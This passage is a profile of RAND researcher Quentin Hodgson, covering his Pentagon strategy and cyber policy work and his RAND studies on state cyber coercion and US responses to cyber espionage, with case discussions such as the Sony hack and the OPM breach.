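# Quentin E. Hodgson's career in defense cyber policy and research at RAND

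## Who is Quentin Hodgson, and how did he come to work on cyber policy?

Quentin E. Hodgson is a senior international and defense researcher at RAND, a nonprofit research organization that does much of its work for the US government. Before that, he spent 13 years at the US Department of Defense, where he helped write policy and was Director for Cyber Plans, Operations and Programs from 2011 to 2014. At RAND he has studied what governments should do about cyberattacks. His research covers whether states manage to coerce one another with them (the subject of a 2019 report), how to respond to foreign spying, how to protect election systems and, in a 2025 report, what to do about AI that can carry out attacks itself.

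A cyber operation uses computer networks to spy on, disrupt, damage or influence a target. Cyber espionage is one kind, in which the intruder breaks into networks to obtain information without aiming to damage them. A spy who copies files and a saboteur who wants to shut down a power station may get in by the same route, so a victim who finds an intruder can't always tell which one it is. Attribution means working out who carried out an operation, which a government needs to know before it can punish or threaten anyone in particular.

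At the Pentagon, Hodgson worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense (OSD), the civilian staff that helps the US defense secretary set policy, plans and budgets. OSD's policy staff write guidance for the people who command troops and for the Army, Navy and other services that recruit and equip them.

### Writing strategy for Robert Gates

The fullest account of Hodgson's background is the author note to *Enhancing Cyber Defence to Protect North American Critical Infrastructure Networks*, an interview that the CDA Institute, a Canadian defense think tank, held with him after the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline. He has two master's degrees. He studied international relations at Johns Hopkins University's School of Advanced International Studies, and national resource management at a US military graduate school, the Industrial College of the Armed Forces. He was also a Fulbright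 scholar affiliated with the University of Potsdam in Germany. The note doesn't include years for the degrees or the Fulbright. The 13 years at the Defense Department and the dates of the cyber post come from *Quentin Hodgson*, a short profile on the website of VoiceAmerica, an internet radio network. The profile doesn't include the date he joined the department.

His best-known work there, the 2008 National Defense Strategy, had little to do with computers. A US defense secretary uses a National Defense Strategy to set priorities for the whole department. It follows the president's National Security Strategy and guides war plans, intelligence and the development of forces. In *How to write a defense strategy that sticks*, an August 2025 article for Defense One, Hodgson calls himself the principal author of Defense Secretary Robert Gates's strategy. The evidence for this is that statement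 and his author notes, since the catalog page of the Department of Defense's *National Defense Strategy* (2008) names no author. Hodgson recalls that it was published in May 2008, but the catalog date is June.

The strategy had five objectives: defend the homeland, win the "Long War," promote security, deter conflict and win the nation's wars. The Long War was the fight against al-Qaeda and similar movements, and the department made it the central objective for the foreseeable future. It expected to win more by helping partner governments defend and govern themselves than by doing the fighting itself. Local politics and economic development would probably matter more than capturing or killing terrorists. The fairly modest definition of victory included reducing extremist groups to a nuisance that the police could handle.

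The department's top priority was therefore to get better at irregular warfare, meaning war against insurgents and terrorists rather than regular armies, though it warned against preparing only for such wars. The United States would encourage China to become a "responsible stakeholder" while hedging against its military growth. The department also admitted that it couldn't do everything and sorted the resulting risks into four categories: whether today's force could carry out the strategy at an acceptable cost, whether the department could handle future challengers, whether it could recruit and keep people, and whether its new commands and business practices would work.

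Only a small part of the text covers cyber, but it raises some of the problems Hodgson later studied. The Department of Defense warned that small groups could attack weak points in cyberspace and interrupt power and information networks. It did not think the military should lead in protecting them, because the authority and much of the capability lay with other agencies, state and local governments and private companies. It wanted to tailor deterrence to each adversary, which is hard when the adversary can't be identified, and it acknowledged that global communications made some attacks harder to trace. Part of its answer was to make the country resilient, because an attack looks less worthwhile if the target can absorb it and recover quickly. The department also wrote that the government must consider which non-lethal actions amount to an attack on US sovereignty and which of those might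 call for force, but it offered no test for deciding.

### The cyber post, 2011 to 2014

After the department's 2010 Quadrennial Defense Review, a periodic review of strategy and forces, Hodgson led efforts to reform its force planning and analysis, which is roughly how it works out what kind of military it needs and how large. In 2011 he took the cyber job. His author notes don't explain the move or list his decisions in the post. The official accounts of those years quote other people, so they document what the department was doing but not what Hodgson did.

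US Cyber Command, the military headquarters for operations in cyberspace, was established only in 2009, and the Defense Department released its first strategy for operating there in July 2011. At a March 2012 House Armed Services Committee hearing, recorded in *Budget Request for Information Technology and Cyber Operations Programs* (2012), the department's chief information officer put the cybersecurity request for the coming year at about $3.4 billion, including $182 million for Cyber Command. The command's head, General Keith Alexander, listed five areas of work: building and training a force, making networks easier to defend, getting the legal authorities right, working as a team across government, and developing a concept for operating. He told the committee that the risks were growing faster than the progress.

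*DOD at Work on New Cyber Strategy, Senior Military Advisor Says* (Pellerin, 2013), an article from the Pentagon's news service, described three kinds of teams in the force. National mission teams would counter attacks on the country, a larger set of combat mission teams would support regional commanders in their military operations, and the largest set, the cyber protection teams, would defend the military's networks. Building the force took years. In written answers published in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Questions for Eric Rosenbach* in early 2014, Rosenbach, then the Pentagon's deputy assistant secretary for cyber policy, still described the effort as "in its infancy" and did not expect the whole force to mature before fiscal year 2016.

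The department was also revising its standing rules of engagement, which set out when military units may act to defend themselves or the country. The cyber version dated from 2005 and dealt more with running secure computer systems than with operating against an adversary. In June 2013, Rosenbach said a revision was complete and close to being signed (Pellerin, 2013, *DOD Readies Elements Crucial to Cyber Operations*). He distinguished these rules from the policy on offensive operations, which was set by PPD-20, a classified presidential directive from October 2012. Although the department was building teams to support combat, the directive called for the government to take the least action necessary against a threat and to prefer network defense and law enforcement. Rosenbach expected offensive operations to be extremely rare, with the president making the decision.

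The division of cyber responsibilities in these years bears on Hodgson's later subjects. Attributing cyberattacks was mainly the job of others outside the Pentagon. Pellerin quotes Major General John Davis, a senior military adviser on cyber, assigning it to the intelligence community, while the FBI led investigations and the Department of Homeland Security protected civilian infrastructure. A military response to a cyberattack would therefore depend on others identifying the attacker.

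The other issue was the overlap between espionage and military operations. Cyber Command had developed alongside the National Security Agency, the US electronic spying agency, and relied heavily on its tools. Congress wanted the command to have its own infrastructure, cheap enough to discard if an adversary discovered it. Rosenbach agreed, because an adversary who detected a military operation could otherwise discover an intelligence operation running on the same equipment. He told the Senate Armed Services Committee that he expected the two kinds of operations to become more separate as their targets diverged, though they would still share some targets, such as foreign hackers.

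### From MITRE to RAND

Hodgson's next known employer was MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for federal agencies. Neither of his longer author notes gives his start date there. He worked on cybersecurity, capacity building and strategic planning projects for the Departments of State and Homeland Security, then moved to RAND in 2017.

RAND describes itself as nonprofit and nonpartisan. One of its parts, the National Defense Research Institute, is a federally funded research and development center, a private body that the government pays to do research for it over the long term. RAND's job notice on ClearanceJobs lists OSD, the Joint Staff and the military's combatant commands among those it works with. Typically an agency commissions a study, RAND's researchers carry it out, and the published report names the agency. *Defending the Homeland Against Critical Infrastructure Attacks*,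 for instance, states that RAND prepared the research for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. RAND's researchers therefore write for a reader who wants the answer but who often chose the question too, whereas members of a university department choose their own topics. Hodgson's sponsors have included OSD, Homeland Security, the Navy, the Air Force and a NATO command.

In 2023, the Pentagon asked RAND to study how to fit a new assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy into the existing bureaucracy, with Hodgson as one of the study's two leaders, according to unnamed sources in The Record's *In creating a new top cyber job, Pentagon seeks outside help*. Congress had ordered the new post over the Pentagon's opposition, out of frustration that no senior civilian was truly accountable for cyber policy. The study's questions included whether the existing cyber policy office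 should move under the new official. RAND declined to comment.

Representative Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House subcommittee on cyber, was unhappy about the study and complained that the department had a habit of studying things too much. The Record pointed out that an outside study also gives Pentagon leaders political cover if somebody has to lose responsibilities, largely regardless of its findings. In The Record's *Pentagon moves closer to picking leader for top cyber job*, a Pentagon spokesperson confirmed that RAND had delivered the work at the end of September 2023. The department said only that the results would inform its decisions on the new office's structure, resources and staff.

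Some of Hodgson's RAND work deals more directly with day-to-day network defense. In the CDA Institute interview, he described SWARM, an approach he helped develop that adds political signals to the technical traces defenders normally look for. An organization first identifies the hacking groups most likely to want what it has. It then studies their techniques, looks for gaps in its own defenses, and follows world events. Hodgson said defenders should probably have looked harder for North Korean intruders before Donald Trump met Kim Jong Un. He counted RAND among the likely targets because of its work on trade and national security. He acknowledged that the method requires a fairly sophisticated team and ongoing attention.

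Hodgson's author notes also list him on the faculty of the Pardee RAND Graduate School, now called the RAND School of Public Policy. The school has taught policy analysis inside RAND since 1970.

### What he thinks a strategy should do

In August 2025, as Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's staff prepared a new defense strategy, Hodgson returned to the subject of his 2008 work. He argued in Defense One that defense strategies get reduced to labels, which then lose their meaning. Under Donald Rumsfeld the label was "transformation," and soon almost every program was being described as transformational. The Army applied the term to Crusader, a self-propelled gun projected to weigh 70 tons, which the Pentagon's civilian leaders considered outdated. Lloyd Austin's "integrated deterrence" was so poorly defined that people joked about briefing slides that said "stay tuned for more details." "Great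 power competition" became the label for Jim Mattis's 2018 strategy, although the phrase doesn't appear in its unclassified summary and came from a single mention in the 2017 National Security Strategy.

Hodgson thinks wording matters so much because a defense strategy has several audiences. It directs the department's planning and spending, reassures allies and is meant to influence adversaries. After the 2008 strategy came out, he discovered that allies and partners had been counting how many times it mentioned their country to see where they ranked among Washington's priorities. If a drafter adds a country to a sentence just for rhythm, that country's embassy will read the mention as policy. Hodgson also sees harm in filler such as "robust partnerships," because it raises the question of whether some other partnerships are just for show.

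His remedy, borrowed from project management, is to make priority objectives SMART (specific, measurable, achievable, resourced and timebound). This is meant to narrow what he calls the "zone of reasonable interpretation," the range of things people could do while honestly claiming to follow the guidance.

His worked example begins with an instruction to "develop rapid deployment capabilities for the Indo-Pacific theater." Almost anyone could claim to be following it. The Air Force could point to transport planes, the Army to stored equipment, and a headquarters to a study. Hodgson's rewrite gives the task to Indo-Pacific Command, which runs US forces in the region, in coordination with the State Department. By 2027, the command must reach agreements with Japan, Korea and Australia on access and the construction of facilities. These must support the deployment and forward basing of a wing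 of fifth-generation fighters (stealth aircraft such as the F-35) and also suit the next generation of aircraft. In 2027, somebody can check whether the agreements exist and cover such a wing, and Indo-Pacific Command is answerable if they don't.

The rewrite is far harder to evade than the original, but it doesn't pass all five of his own tests. It isn't "resourced" because it doesn't mention money, and whether it is achievable depends on three foreign governments that American commanders can't give orders to.

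Hodgson doesn't want all guidance to look like this. A strategy written that way throughout would be immensely long, the department's many components would struggle to coordinate it and agree to it, and events would quickly overtake it. The detail therefore has to go into the subordinate guidance that follows a strategy, but he thinks that guidance is often done badly. Its writers repeat the strategy's phrases without adding anything, or drop ideas that the strategy called for, usually because they have their own priorities. To counter this, he relies mostly on the secretary's force of personality and on other leaders "singing from the same hymn sheet." That may well be how it works in practice, but it depends heavily on one person's energy and attention.

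He doesn't apply the SMART test to his own 2008 strategy, where the results would have been mixed. "Win the Long War" was as much a label as "transformation." It had an observable condition, that extremist groups be weak enough for the police to manage, but no date. Elsewhere in the strategy, the Department of Defense resolved to "continue to develop innovative capabilities, concept, and organizations," which leaves a very wide zone of reasonable interpretation.

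## Do states use cyberattacks to coerce one another?

States do use cyberattacks to coerce one another, but much less often than they use them to spy, and the coercion seldom works. Hodgson, Logan Ma, Krystyna Marcinek and Karen Schwindt reached that conclusion in *Fighting Shadows in the Dark*, a 2019 RAND report sponsored by the Defense Department. They studied Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, and thought Russia and North Korea were more likely than the other two to have used cyber operations for coercion. They expected states to keep trying, perhaps more often.

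### What counts as coercion

Much of the theory comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling, whose *Arms and Influence* (1966) distinguished coercion from brute force. An army that wants a port can take it, or it can threaten to shell the city until the government hands the port over. The threat's force comes from damage the army hasn't done yet. Schelling called the ability to inflict such damage the power to hurt and thought it worked best when held in reserve.

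He also distinguished compellence from deterrence. Compellence means using threats or limited harm to make another actor do something, such as withdraw its troops. Deterrence means using the prospect of harm or failure to keep another actor from doing something, such as invading. Compellence is usually harder because the target has to back down publicly, while a deterred government can claim it never meant to attack.

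Hodgson and his co-authors quote earlier scholars' textbook model of coercion, in which the coercer tells the target "if you do not do X, I will do Y." The target must know who is making the threat and what they want, and must believe the threat. Lonergan and Poznansky (2023), in *Are We Asking Too Much of Cyber?*, add that the target must also believe the harm won't come if it complies, because otherwise it gains nothing by giving in. They think this condition may be the hardest to meet.

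Cyber operations fit this model badly. If a government announces that it can switch off a rival's power station, the rival will look for the intruder and may well fix the vulnerability. Much of the damage from cyberattacks is fairly minor and reversible. A state that hides behind an invented group of activists can't easily issue an ultimatum in its own name.

Hodgson's team loosened the definition of cyber coercion rather than conclude that it hardly exists. They counted the threat or limited use of cyber operations to make another actor change its behavior, even if the threat was vague and the sender denied responsibility. They chose this definition because the states they studied did not often make distinct threats with clear demands, and tended to act through proxies and deny involvement. Requiring an open ultimatum would have excluded most of the behavior they wanted to explain.

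This was a change from the conference paper that the report grew out of, *Understanding and countering cyber coercion* (2018), which Hodgson wrote alone. There he defined cyber coercion as compelling an opponent to do something it would not normally wish to do, a definition that covers only compellence. He looked at just two countries, North Korea and Russia, and stressed that an operation can be understood only in its political context. The 2019 report relies heavily on the same idea, because a demand that the sender doesn't state has to be inferred from context.

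### Sony, the clearest case

The team used only open sources. For each country, they reviewed its capabilities, its published doctrine and what was known about hacking groups tied to its government, then examined particular incidents. Based on the textbook model, one can ask four questions about any incident: who did it, what did they want, what harm did they threaten or inflict to get it, and did the target give way?

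The 2014 attack on Sony Pictures comes closest to having four clear answers. Sony was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy about assassinating the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un. In November, hackers calling themselves the Guardians of Peace wiped many of the studio's computers and began publishing its emails, salaries and unreleased films. On December 19, the FBI blamed North Korea, which denied responsibility.

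North Korea had protested against the film since June, but the hackers didn't tell Sony to drop it until December, after about two weeks of leaks. Sony executives had earlier received a demand for money. On December 16 the hackers threatened cinemas that showed the film, referring to the September 11 attacks. The big cinema chains pulled out, and Sony canceled the Christmas release the next day. After President Obama said publicly that the studio had made a mistake, Sony released the film online and in a few hundred independent cinemas.

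So the target gave way for about a week, and it's unclear how much of even that was due to hacking, because the cinemas finally gave in to a threat of physical violence. The hack presumably made the threat more believable, since the people making it had already done the studio a lot of damage.

Travis Sharp, then a doctoral candidate at Princeton, thinks this account understates what North Korea achieved. In *On Cyber Coercion*, a War on the Rocks article, Sharp (2017) argues that cyber operations coerce by inflicting losses and destabilizing the target's leadership, until backing down hurts less than holding out. By his account, the attack changed the film's release, reduced its audience, caused $80 million in damage and led a top executive to step down. In response, the United States imposed new, mostly symbolic sanctions on North Korea.

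The damage and the departure are good evidence that the attack hurt Sony, but weaker evidence of coercion, because North Korea hadn't asked for either. The size of the audience matters more, since the attack was presumably meant to stop people from seeing the film, and there is little evidence that it did. About two million people watched it online over the holiday weekend, and perhaps another million saw it in cinemas. A normal release on 2,000 screens would have drawn about 3.6 million people over four days with half the seats filled. With a third filled, it would have drawn 2.4 million, fewer than actually saw the film.

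Sharp anticipates the objection that Sony was only a company and calls it true but irrelevant, partly because the United States might one day want to coerce a weaker actor and could learn from the case. That is a reasonable argument about whether cyber coercion can ever work. It doesn't help much with whether states can coerce one another, because a film studio has no army, can't impose sanctions and depends on cinema chains that can drop its films at short notice.

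### Ukraine, Montenegro, South Korea and Saudi Arabia

In the other cases at least one of the four answers is missing, and usually it is the demand.

In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to roughly 225,000 customers in western Ukraine for several hours, and a year later they caused a shorter blackout in Kyiv. Few people in Ukraine doubted that Russia was responsible, but its motive is much less clear. It may have been warning Ukraine against moving closer to the West, retaliating after saboteurs blew up power lines to Russian-occupied Crimea a few weeks before the first blackout, or testing its tools on a country it was already fighting. Ukraine didn't visibly change course. Hodgson's team put Russia among the likelier coercers, which seems right given how many kinds of pressure it was applying to Ukraine at once, but the blackouts alone don't prove it.

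The demand is easier to guess in the case of Montenegro, a Balkan country that joined NATO in June 2017 despite loud Russian objections. Officials there received emails carrying malware, which three security companies traced to APT28, a hacking group that US intelligence links to Russian military intelligence. If Russia meant this as pressure to stay out of NATO, it failed. But spies also use such emails to get into networks, and Russia had obvious reasons to spy on a country about to join the alliance.

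China objected to South Korea's 2016 agreement to host THAAD, an American missile defense system, mainly because of the system's powerful radar. It stopped group tours to South Korea and closed many of the Chinese stores of Lotte, the conglomerate that had provided the land. Security researchers also reported intrusions into South Korean networks by groups they tied to the Chinese state. Both the sender and the demand were fairly clear, because Chinese officials stated the demand openly through other channels. South Korea kept the system but assured China in late 2017 that it wasn't considering more of them. If that was a concession, the lost tourists and closed stores probably influenced it far more than the hacking did. Hodgson's team judged that China had been "circumspect" about cyber coercion and mostly used its hackers to steal data and silence critics, though it might attempt more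 coercion in future.

Iran is the weakest example of coercion among the four states. In August 2012, malware called Shamoon wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, and a later version hit other Saudi organizations. US officials blamed Iran. A group calling itself the Cutting Sword of Justice claimed the attack and accused the Saudi government of crimes in Syria, Bahrain and elsewhere, but it made no specific demand that Saudi Arabia could have met to prevent a second attack. Iran had recently suffered destructive cyberattacks on its nuclear program and oil industry, so retaliation explains Shamoon at least as well as coercion does.

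### How often it happens

Hodgson's team also counted the operations in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Operations Tracker*, a public database of incidents since 2005 with a suspected state sponsor. Of the 288 operations listed at the time, 237 (82 percent) were espionage and 23 (about 8 percent) were sabotage or destruction of data. The other 28 fell into the tracker's remaining categories, which include flooding a network with traffic, defacing websites and publishing private information.

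The number of coercive operations could be smaller or larger than 23, because the tracker sorts operations by what the hackers did, and coercion depends on why they did it. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, was sabotage. It was closer to brute force than coercion because it slowed Iran's nuclear program, as its makers intended, whether or not any Iranian official changed his mind. Spies, meanwhile, may steal embarrassing emails that somebody later uses for blackmail, and a modest flood of traffic against a bank can be a warning.

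An older data set includes judgments about aims. In *The dynamics of cyber conflict between rival antagonists, 2001–11*, Valeriano and Maness (2014) tried to collect every known cyber interaction between rival states over the decade. Hodgson's team found only four cases in the data set that aimed to change a state's behavior, and two of those were the same operation, leaving three distinct operations.

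Writing for the Cato Institute in 2019, Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen counted 272 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016 and found that 11 of them, or 4 percent, seemed to produce even a temporary political concession. In all 11, the state also used other tools such as sanctions, negotiations or military threats. The 4 percent may understate how often coercion succeeds, because most of the 272 were espionage or minor disruption that may not have been meant to win a concession. Gomez (2018), who complains that cyber coercion lacks a clear operational definition, gives a similar figure of under 5 percent for coercive operations specifically. The two estimates are probably not independent, because Gomez draws on earlier work by Valeriano, Jensen and Maness.

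All of these counts can miss incidents. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that its tracker is skewed toward countries where English is widely spoken and contains only what has become public. The second limit could be serious for coercion, because a government that gave in to a private threat would have good reason to keep it secret, while a failed attempt that ends in a blackout makes the news. The true success rate could be higher than 4 percent, though nobody has shown that it is.

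The 4 percent figure is less damning than it looks because, as Lonergan and Poznansky point out, coercion routinely fails whatever the tool. Years of sanctions on North Korea have achieved little, and strategic bombing has often failed to break the other side's will. Leaders use cyber operations because the alternatives are worse, and cyber operations let them show that they're doing something without sending troops. This is a better explanation than Hodgson's team had for its forecast that states would keep trying. It also suggests why the attempts fail, since a target that sees its opponent choose an option that risks little may conclude that the opponent isn't very determined.

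### Is the definition too loose?

Pavel Karasev, a research fellow at Moscow State University's Institute of Information Security Issues, sharply criticized the report in a review for the Russian International Affairs Council, a think tank that the Russian government helped set up. He argues that Hodgson's team quoted the textbook model of coercion approvingly and then discarded its essential parts, and he asks, "what remains of coercion if its defining characteristics are removed?" In his view, a state that wants to coerce another has to make its intentions known somehow. He writes that Russia detected 4 billion hostile actions against its public infrastructure in 2018, and that nobody could pick out a political demand among so many.

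The torrent is a poor example because totals like that normally consist overwhelmingly of automated probes, and a city can tell a blackout from a probe. Karasev also misreads Schelling. He says Schelling draws a clear line between deterrence and coercion, but in the passage he quotes, Schelling treats coercion as the broader concept and separates deterrence from compellence.

Karasev's main objection holds despite these mistakes. If a hostile neighbor does some damage and analysts may supply the demand themselves, they will nearly always find one. Karasev cites a 2019 New York Times report that the United States had carried out offensive operations against Russia's power grid. Nobody announced a threat or a demand, but he argues that by the RAND standard, given the tension between the US and Russia, the story itself was a clear signal of coercion. Hodgson's team could accept that conclusion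 without contradicting themselves, but it would be awkward for a study that examined only Russia, China, Iran and North Korea.

The choice of countries is a weakness. Valeriano and Jensen associate most of the 11 concessions they identified with long-running US counterespionage operations, usually against China or Russia. If they're right, Hodgson's team left out the country with the best record of gaining concessions through cyber operations.

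Karasev is also right that the public evidence comes largely from security companies, among them FireEye and Mandiant, whose leaders had ties to the US military and intelligence agencies. This is a good reason to be cautious about any single attribution, but not to assume the attributions are wrong, and he offers little against most of them. In October 2020, after his review, the US Justice Department charged six Russian military intelligence officers over attacks that included the Ukrainian blackouts. A US government indictment probably wouldn't persuade him, but this one names the officers and describes what each allegedly did.

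Hodgson's team applied their definition of coercion sparingly, which partly answers the charge that it is too loose. They called coercive operations a small subset of the total, acknowledged that not all of their cases were explicit coercion, and found the evidence weaker for two of their four countries. The two sides' positions are also closer than they sound. Karasev concedes that demands and threats can be implicit, provided the victim is aware of them and understands them correctly. The team's account also requires the victim to understand something, because otherwise the operation couldn't change anyone's behavior.

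A stricter test that both could accept is whether the victim could have worked out how to make the attacks stop. Sony and South Korea could have, and Montenegro probably could have, if the emails were pressure at all. Ukraine and Saudi Arabia would have had to guess. By this test, the looser definition is right to include attackers who hide their identity, because victims often know who is attacking them, but including vague demands is much harder to justify.

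Harknett and Smeets offer another explanation for the cases that fail the test. In *Cyber campaigns and strategic outcomes*, they argue that linked cyber operations can serve a state's strategy without coercing anyone. Repeated attacks on Ukraine would weaken the country and use up its money and attention whatever its government decided. This explanation fits the blackouts rather well without requiring a hidden demand.

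### Warning, deterrence and response

In their final chapter, Hodgson's team urged the United States and its allies to develop ways to recognize cyber coercion as it emerges, and strategies to deter and counter it. The emphasis on warning follows from the team's loose definition of coercion. Analysts who wait for an ultimatum will miss most of what the team counted, so they have to interpret intrusions alongside political events, such as a country's application to join NATO. This can cause false alarms, because more than four-fifths of known state operations are espionage, and an intrusion during a diplomatic crisis is still most likely to be spying.

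Threats of punishment are hard to use against an attacker nobody can identify, a problem the 2008 National Defense Strategy had already raised, whereas resilience works against any attacker. Valeriano and Jensen are also skeptical of punishment because, in their data, attacks neither provoked many further attacks nor deterred them. Only 89 of the 272 operations drew a cyber response within a year. They recommend that the United States harden its systems, share intelligence with allies and avoid preemptive strikes on other great powers.

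Karasev complains that the team offered only ways to fight back. He would rather states build on the norms of responsible behavior that a United Nations expert group drew up. The record of those norms isn't encouraging. In July 2015 the group, which included a Russian expert, agreed that states should not knowingly damage one another's critical infrastructure, and the first Ukrainian blackout came five months later. Hodgson does give diplomacy a role in his later study of US responses to espionage, *Many Hands in the Cookie Jar* (Hodgson, Shokh and Balk, 2022).

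Since 2019 the discussion has shifted toward China and deterrence. Lonergan and Poznansky cite a 2023 US intelligence assessment that China, if it thought war was imminent, would almost certainly consider attacking American infrastructure, partly to create panic and deter the United States from acting. They doubt this would work and think it might rally the public instead, but they still want more spending on defense because the attacks would cause disruption even if they failed to coerce. In *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*, a 2025 paper for the British defense think tank RUSI, Hurel and Mott consider intruders who enter networks in advance so they can disrupt them later. They recommend tailoring deterrence to each adversary and being clear enough about red lines to make threats credible, while keeping some ambiguity.

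## What did he find about answering cyber espionage and protecting elections?

Hodgson found that the United States has mostly answered foreign cyber espionage by patching its own defenses, and that the spying has grown. China made the one clear concession in 2015, but it didn't last, and it covered the theft of business secrets rather than spying on the government. Hodgson also helped devise a way for election officials to rank the cyberattacks they might face. Tampering with official election websites ranked highest, ahead of tampering with voting machines.

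### Five break-ins

In December 2020, the security company FireEye traced a break-in on its own network to an update of Orion, a network management program made by SolarWinds. Nine federal agencies and about 100 companies were also victims, and analysts blamed Russia. Senator Richard Durbin called it "virtually a declaration of war," although the hackers seemed to be spying. While politicians called for a response, Hodgson and colleagues Yuliya Shokh and Jonathan Balk studied what earlier responses had achieved. They did the research for *Many Hands in the Cookie Jar* between March and November 2021, and OSD, Hodgson's former employer, sponsored it.

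Hodgson and his coauthors chose three Russian cases and two Chinese ones, all involving US government networks. They relied on public sources and ten anonymous interviews with people who had been involved. The possible responses they listed ranged from sanctions, expulsions of diplomats and prosecutions to offensive cyber operations and ordinary military force. They didn't expect Russia or China to give up spying, so they looked for smaller improvements: fewer operations, less sensitive targets or less destructive methods.

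The earliest case, which the FBI called Moonlight Maze, began in the late 1990s with the theft of sensitive research material from the Defense Department, NASA and others. At first, investigators only watched, because hacking back could have looked like an act of war. They also set up a honeypot, a fake website meant to attract the hackers, and the files stolen from it carried a trackable beacon. The FBI then asked Russia for help. Russian investigators were surprisingly cooperative until Russia's intelligence service denied responsibility. The intrusions stopped briefly after FBI agents visited Moscow in April 1999, but within months investigators found a new one, with code that was harder to break. Confronting Russia may mainly have taught its hackers to hide better.

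One former official told Hodgson and colleagues that the government hadn't considered retaliation or diplomacy, partly "because we were doing [cyber espionage] too, and more of it." That recollection is incomplete, since the State Department eventually sent Russia a formal protest, but the same reason for holding back came up in the later cases.

In Titan Rain, a series of intrusions in the early 2000s, Chinese hackers stole 10 to 20 terabytes of data from the Defense Department's unclassified network. Officials thought military action would be disproportionate and didn't seriously consider hacking back. They complained about China in private but were reluctant to blame it publicly. The FBI and Army intelligence investigated, and in 2008 the Bush administration started a program to strengthen federal networks, but Chinese spying increased.

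In October 2008, the National Security Agency (NSA) found malware called Agent.btz on the military's classified networks, which it had reached on removable drives. The Pentagon banned thumb drives and spent 14 months clearing the infection. One of its cyber units proposed disabling the malware on civilian and foreign networks as well, but senior officials refused because the intrusion looked like espionage rather than an attack. Officials also felt that careless U.S. security was partly to blame, and one doubted that Russia had meant to reach classified networks. There is no sign that the malware got any data out of the classified networks. According to the interviewees, the episode prompted Gates to create Cyber Command. Russia reacted to the new command but didn't noticeably cut back its spying.

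By October 2014, hackers had broken into unclassified email systems at the State Department and the White House and read some of President Obama's messages. They fought defenders' attempts to remove them, which earlier intruders had not done. Investigators suspected Russia, but the administration wouldn't say so because officials worried about escalation and naming a government would have put them under pressure to act. In April 2015, Obama signed an order on sanctions for serious malicious cyber activity. Hodgson and his colleagues treat those sanctions as part of the response in one passage and call the connection unclear in another. They saw no effect on Russia.

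### The one concession

The fifth case was the theft of records from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which holds the files of federal employees. Defenders detected one intruder in March 2014 but didn't identify a second until April 2015. The hackers took 4.2 million personnel files, 5.6 million fingerprint records and 21.5 million records from security clearance investigations, including details about employees' relatives. The government quickly concluded that China was responsible but didn't say so publicly, partly to avoid revealing how it knew. Michael Hayden, a former head of the NSA and the CIA, said he would have stolen the same kind of records "in a heartbeat."

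American officials considered diplomatic, economic and operational responses, though some doubted that they should respond at all. With Xi Jinping about to visit Washington, they privately told their Chinese counterparts that the United States held China responsible and was considering sanctions over its widespread espionage, including theft from companies. China quickly sent a high-level delegation to negotiate. In September 2015, Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal intellectual property through computer networks for commercial advantage, and that the two governments would help each other investigate cybercrime.

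This was successful compellence. Unlike most of the cases in Hodgson's work on coercion, it had a known sender, a fairly clear demand and a specific threat. However, the threatened harm was economic, and China badly wanted the summit to go well. Economic espionage fell markedly in the following months, but some interviewees suggested that Xi may also have been bringing unruly hacking units under control for his own reasons, and a military reorganization centralized them around that time. Chinese cyber activity has increased again since 2016.

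The agreement did not cover spying on governments, so China made no promise about operations like the one that had just taken OPM's files. By the study's measures, none of the five responses clearly produced a lasting reduction in spying on US government networks.

### Did weak responses encourage more spying?

Hodgson and colleagues write that a lack of response appears to have emboldened Russia and China. This is plausible, but spying would probably have grown anyway as governments put more information online, and the five cases can't separate the two explanations. The cases are also a poor test of whether punishment works, because in four of them the United States punished hardly anyone.

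SolarWinds, which the researchers didn't include among their five cases, might have been a better test. They do mention that the Biden administration issued a sanctions order against Russia in April 2021, and that the New York Times reported that October that Russia had resumed broad surveillance regardless.

A more basic problem is that the five cases can't show how often deterrence succeeds, because each is a break-in it failed to prevent. If fear of the American response ever persuaded a government to leave a network alone, there was no incident to study.

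Secrecy makes this worse. The team avoided classified sources so that it could publish widely, and a covert response could therefore look like no response. A fall in detected intrusions could also mean that the hackers had become stealthier, as the Russians seem to have done after Moonlight Maze. The interviews couldn't fill all these gaps. Only one covered Titan Rain, while Agent.btz and the 2014 break-ins had two each, and some interviewees knew about policy but not operations, or the reverse.

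The evidence is weakest on whether other countries drew lessons from these cases. The researchers conclude that US responses had little effect on those countries, but also say it's unclear what China, for example, made of the public silence after Agent.btz. The cases explain well why American officials held back. They lacked public proof, feared escalation and didn't want to condemn something their own agencies did.

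### Making spying less rewarding

Hodgson and colleagues still reject the conclusion that the United States must simply tolerate cyber espionage. They want governments to agree on limits that would allow targeted intelligence gathering but not indiscriminate operations. Such limits could work for cases like the SolarWinds hack, which put thousands of customers at risk. They are harder to apply to the OPM breach, in which hackers targeted a single agency and took data on millions of people. The team also acknowledges that Russia and China might ignore the limits unless they faced consequences for breaking them.

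The second recommendation is to search government networks for intruders who are already inside, rather than wait for an alarm. Cyber Command apparently did this for Montenegro in 2019, at its government's request. Congress has also authorized the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps protect federal networks, to search other agencies' networks for intruders without notice to those agencies.

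The most distinctive proposal is to use more deception. If the government plants false documents among real ones, a spy who steals them may reach the wrong conclusion or stop trusting the rest. Military technology is one promising area, because a rival might copy a design that doesn't quite work. Hodgson and his co-authors acknowledge that American staff could rely on the false data by accident, or that a misled adversary could make a dangerous miscalculation. The deception also has to stay secret, which gets harder as more people learn of it.

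Deception avoids the difficulty that ran through all five cases, because a government can mislead spies without calling espionage illegitimate. But none of the cases tested deception. The Moonlight Maze honeypot came closest, but investigators used it to track the hackers, not to mislead them. Hodgson and his coauthors think it highly unlikely that any of these measures would stop the spying.

### When an intrusion becomes an emergency

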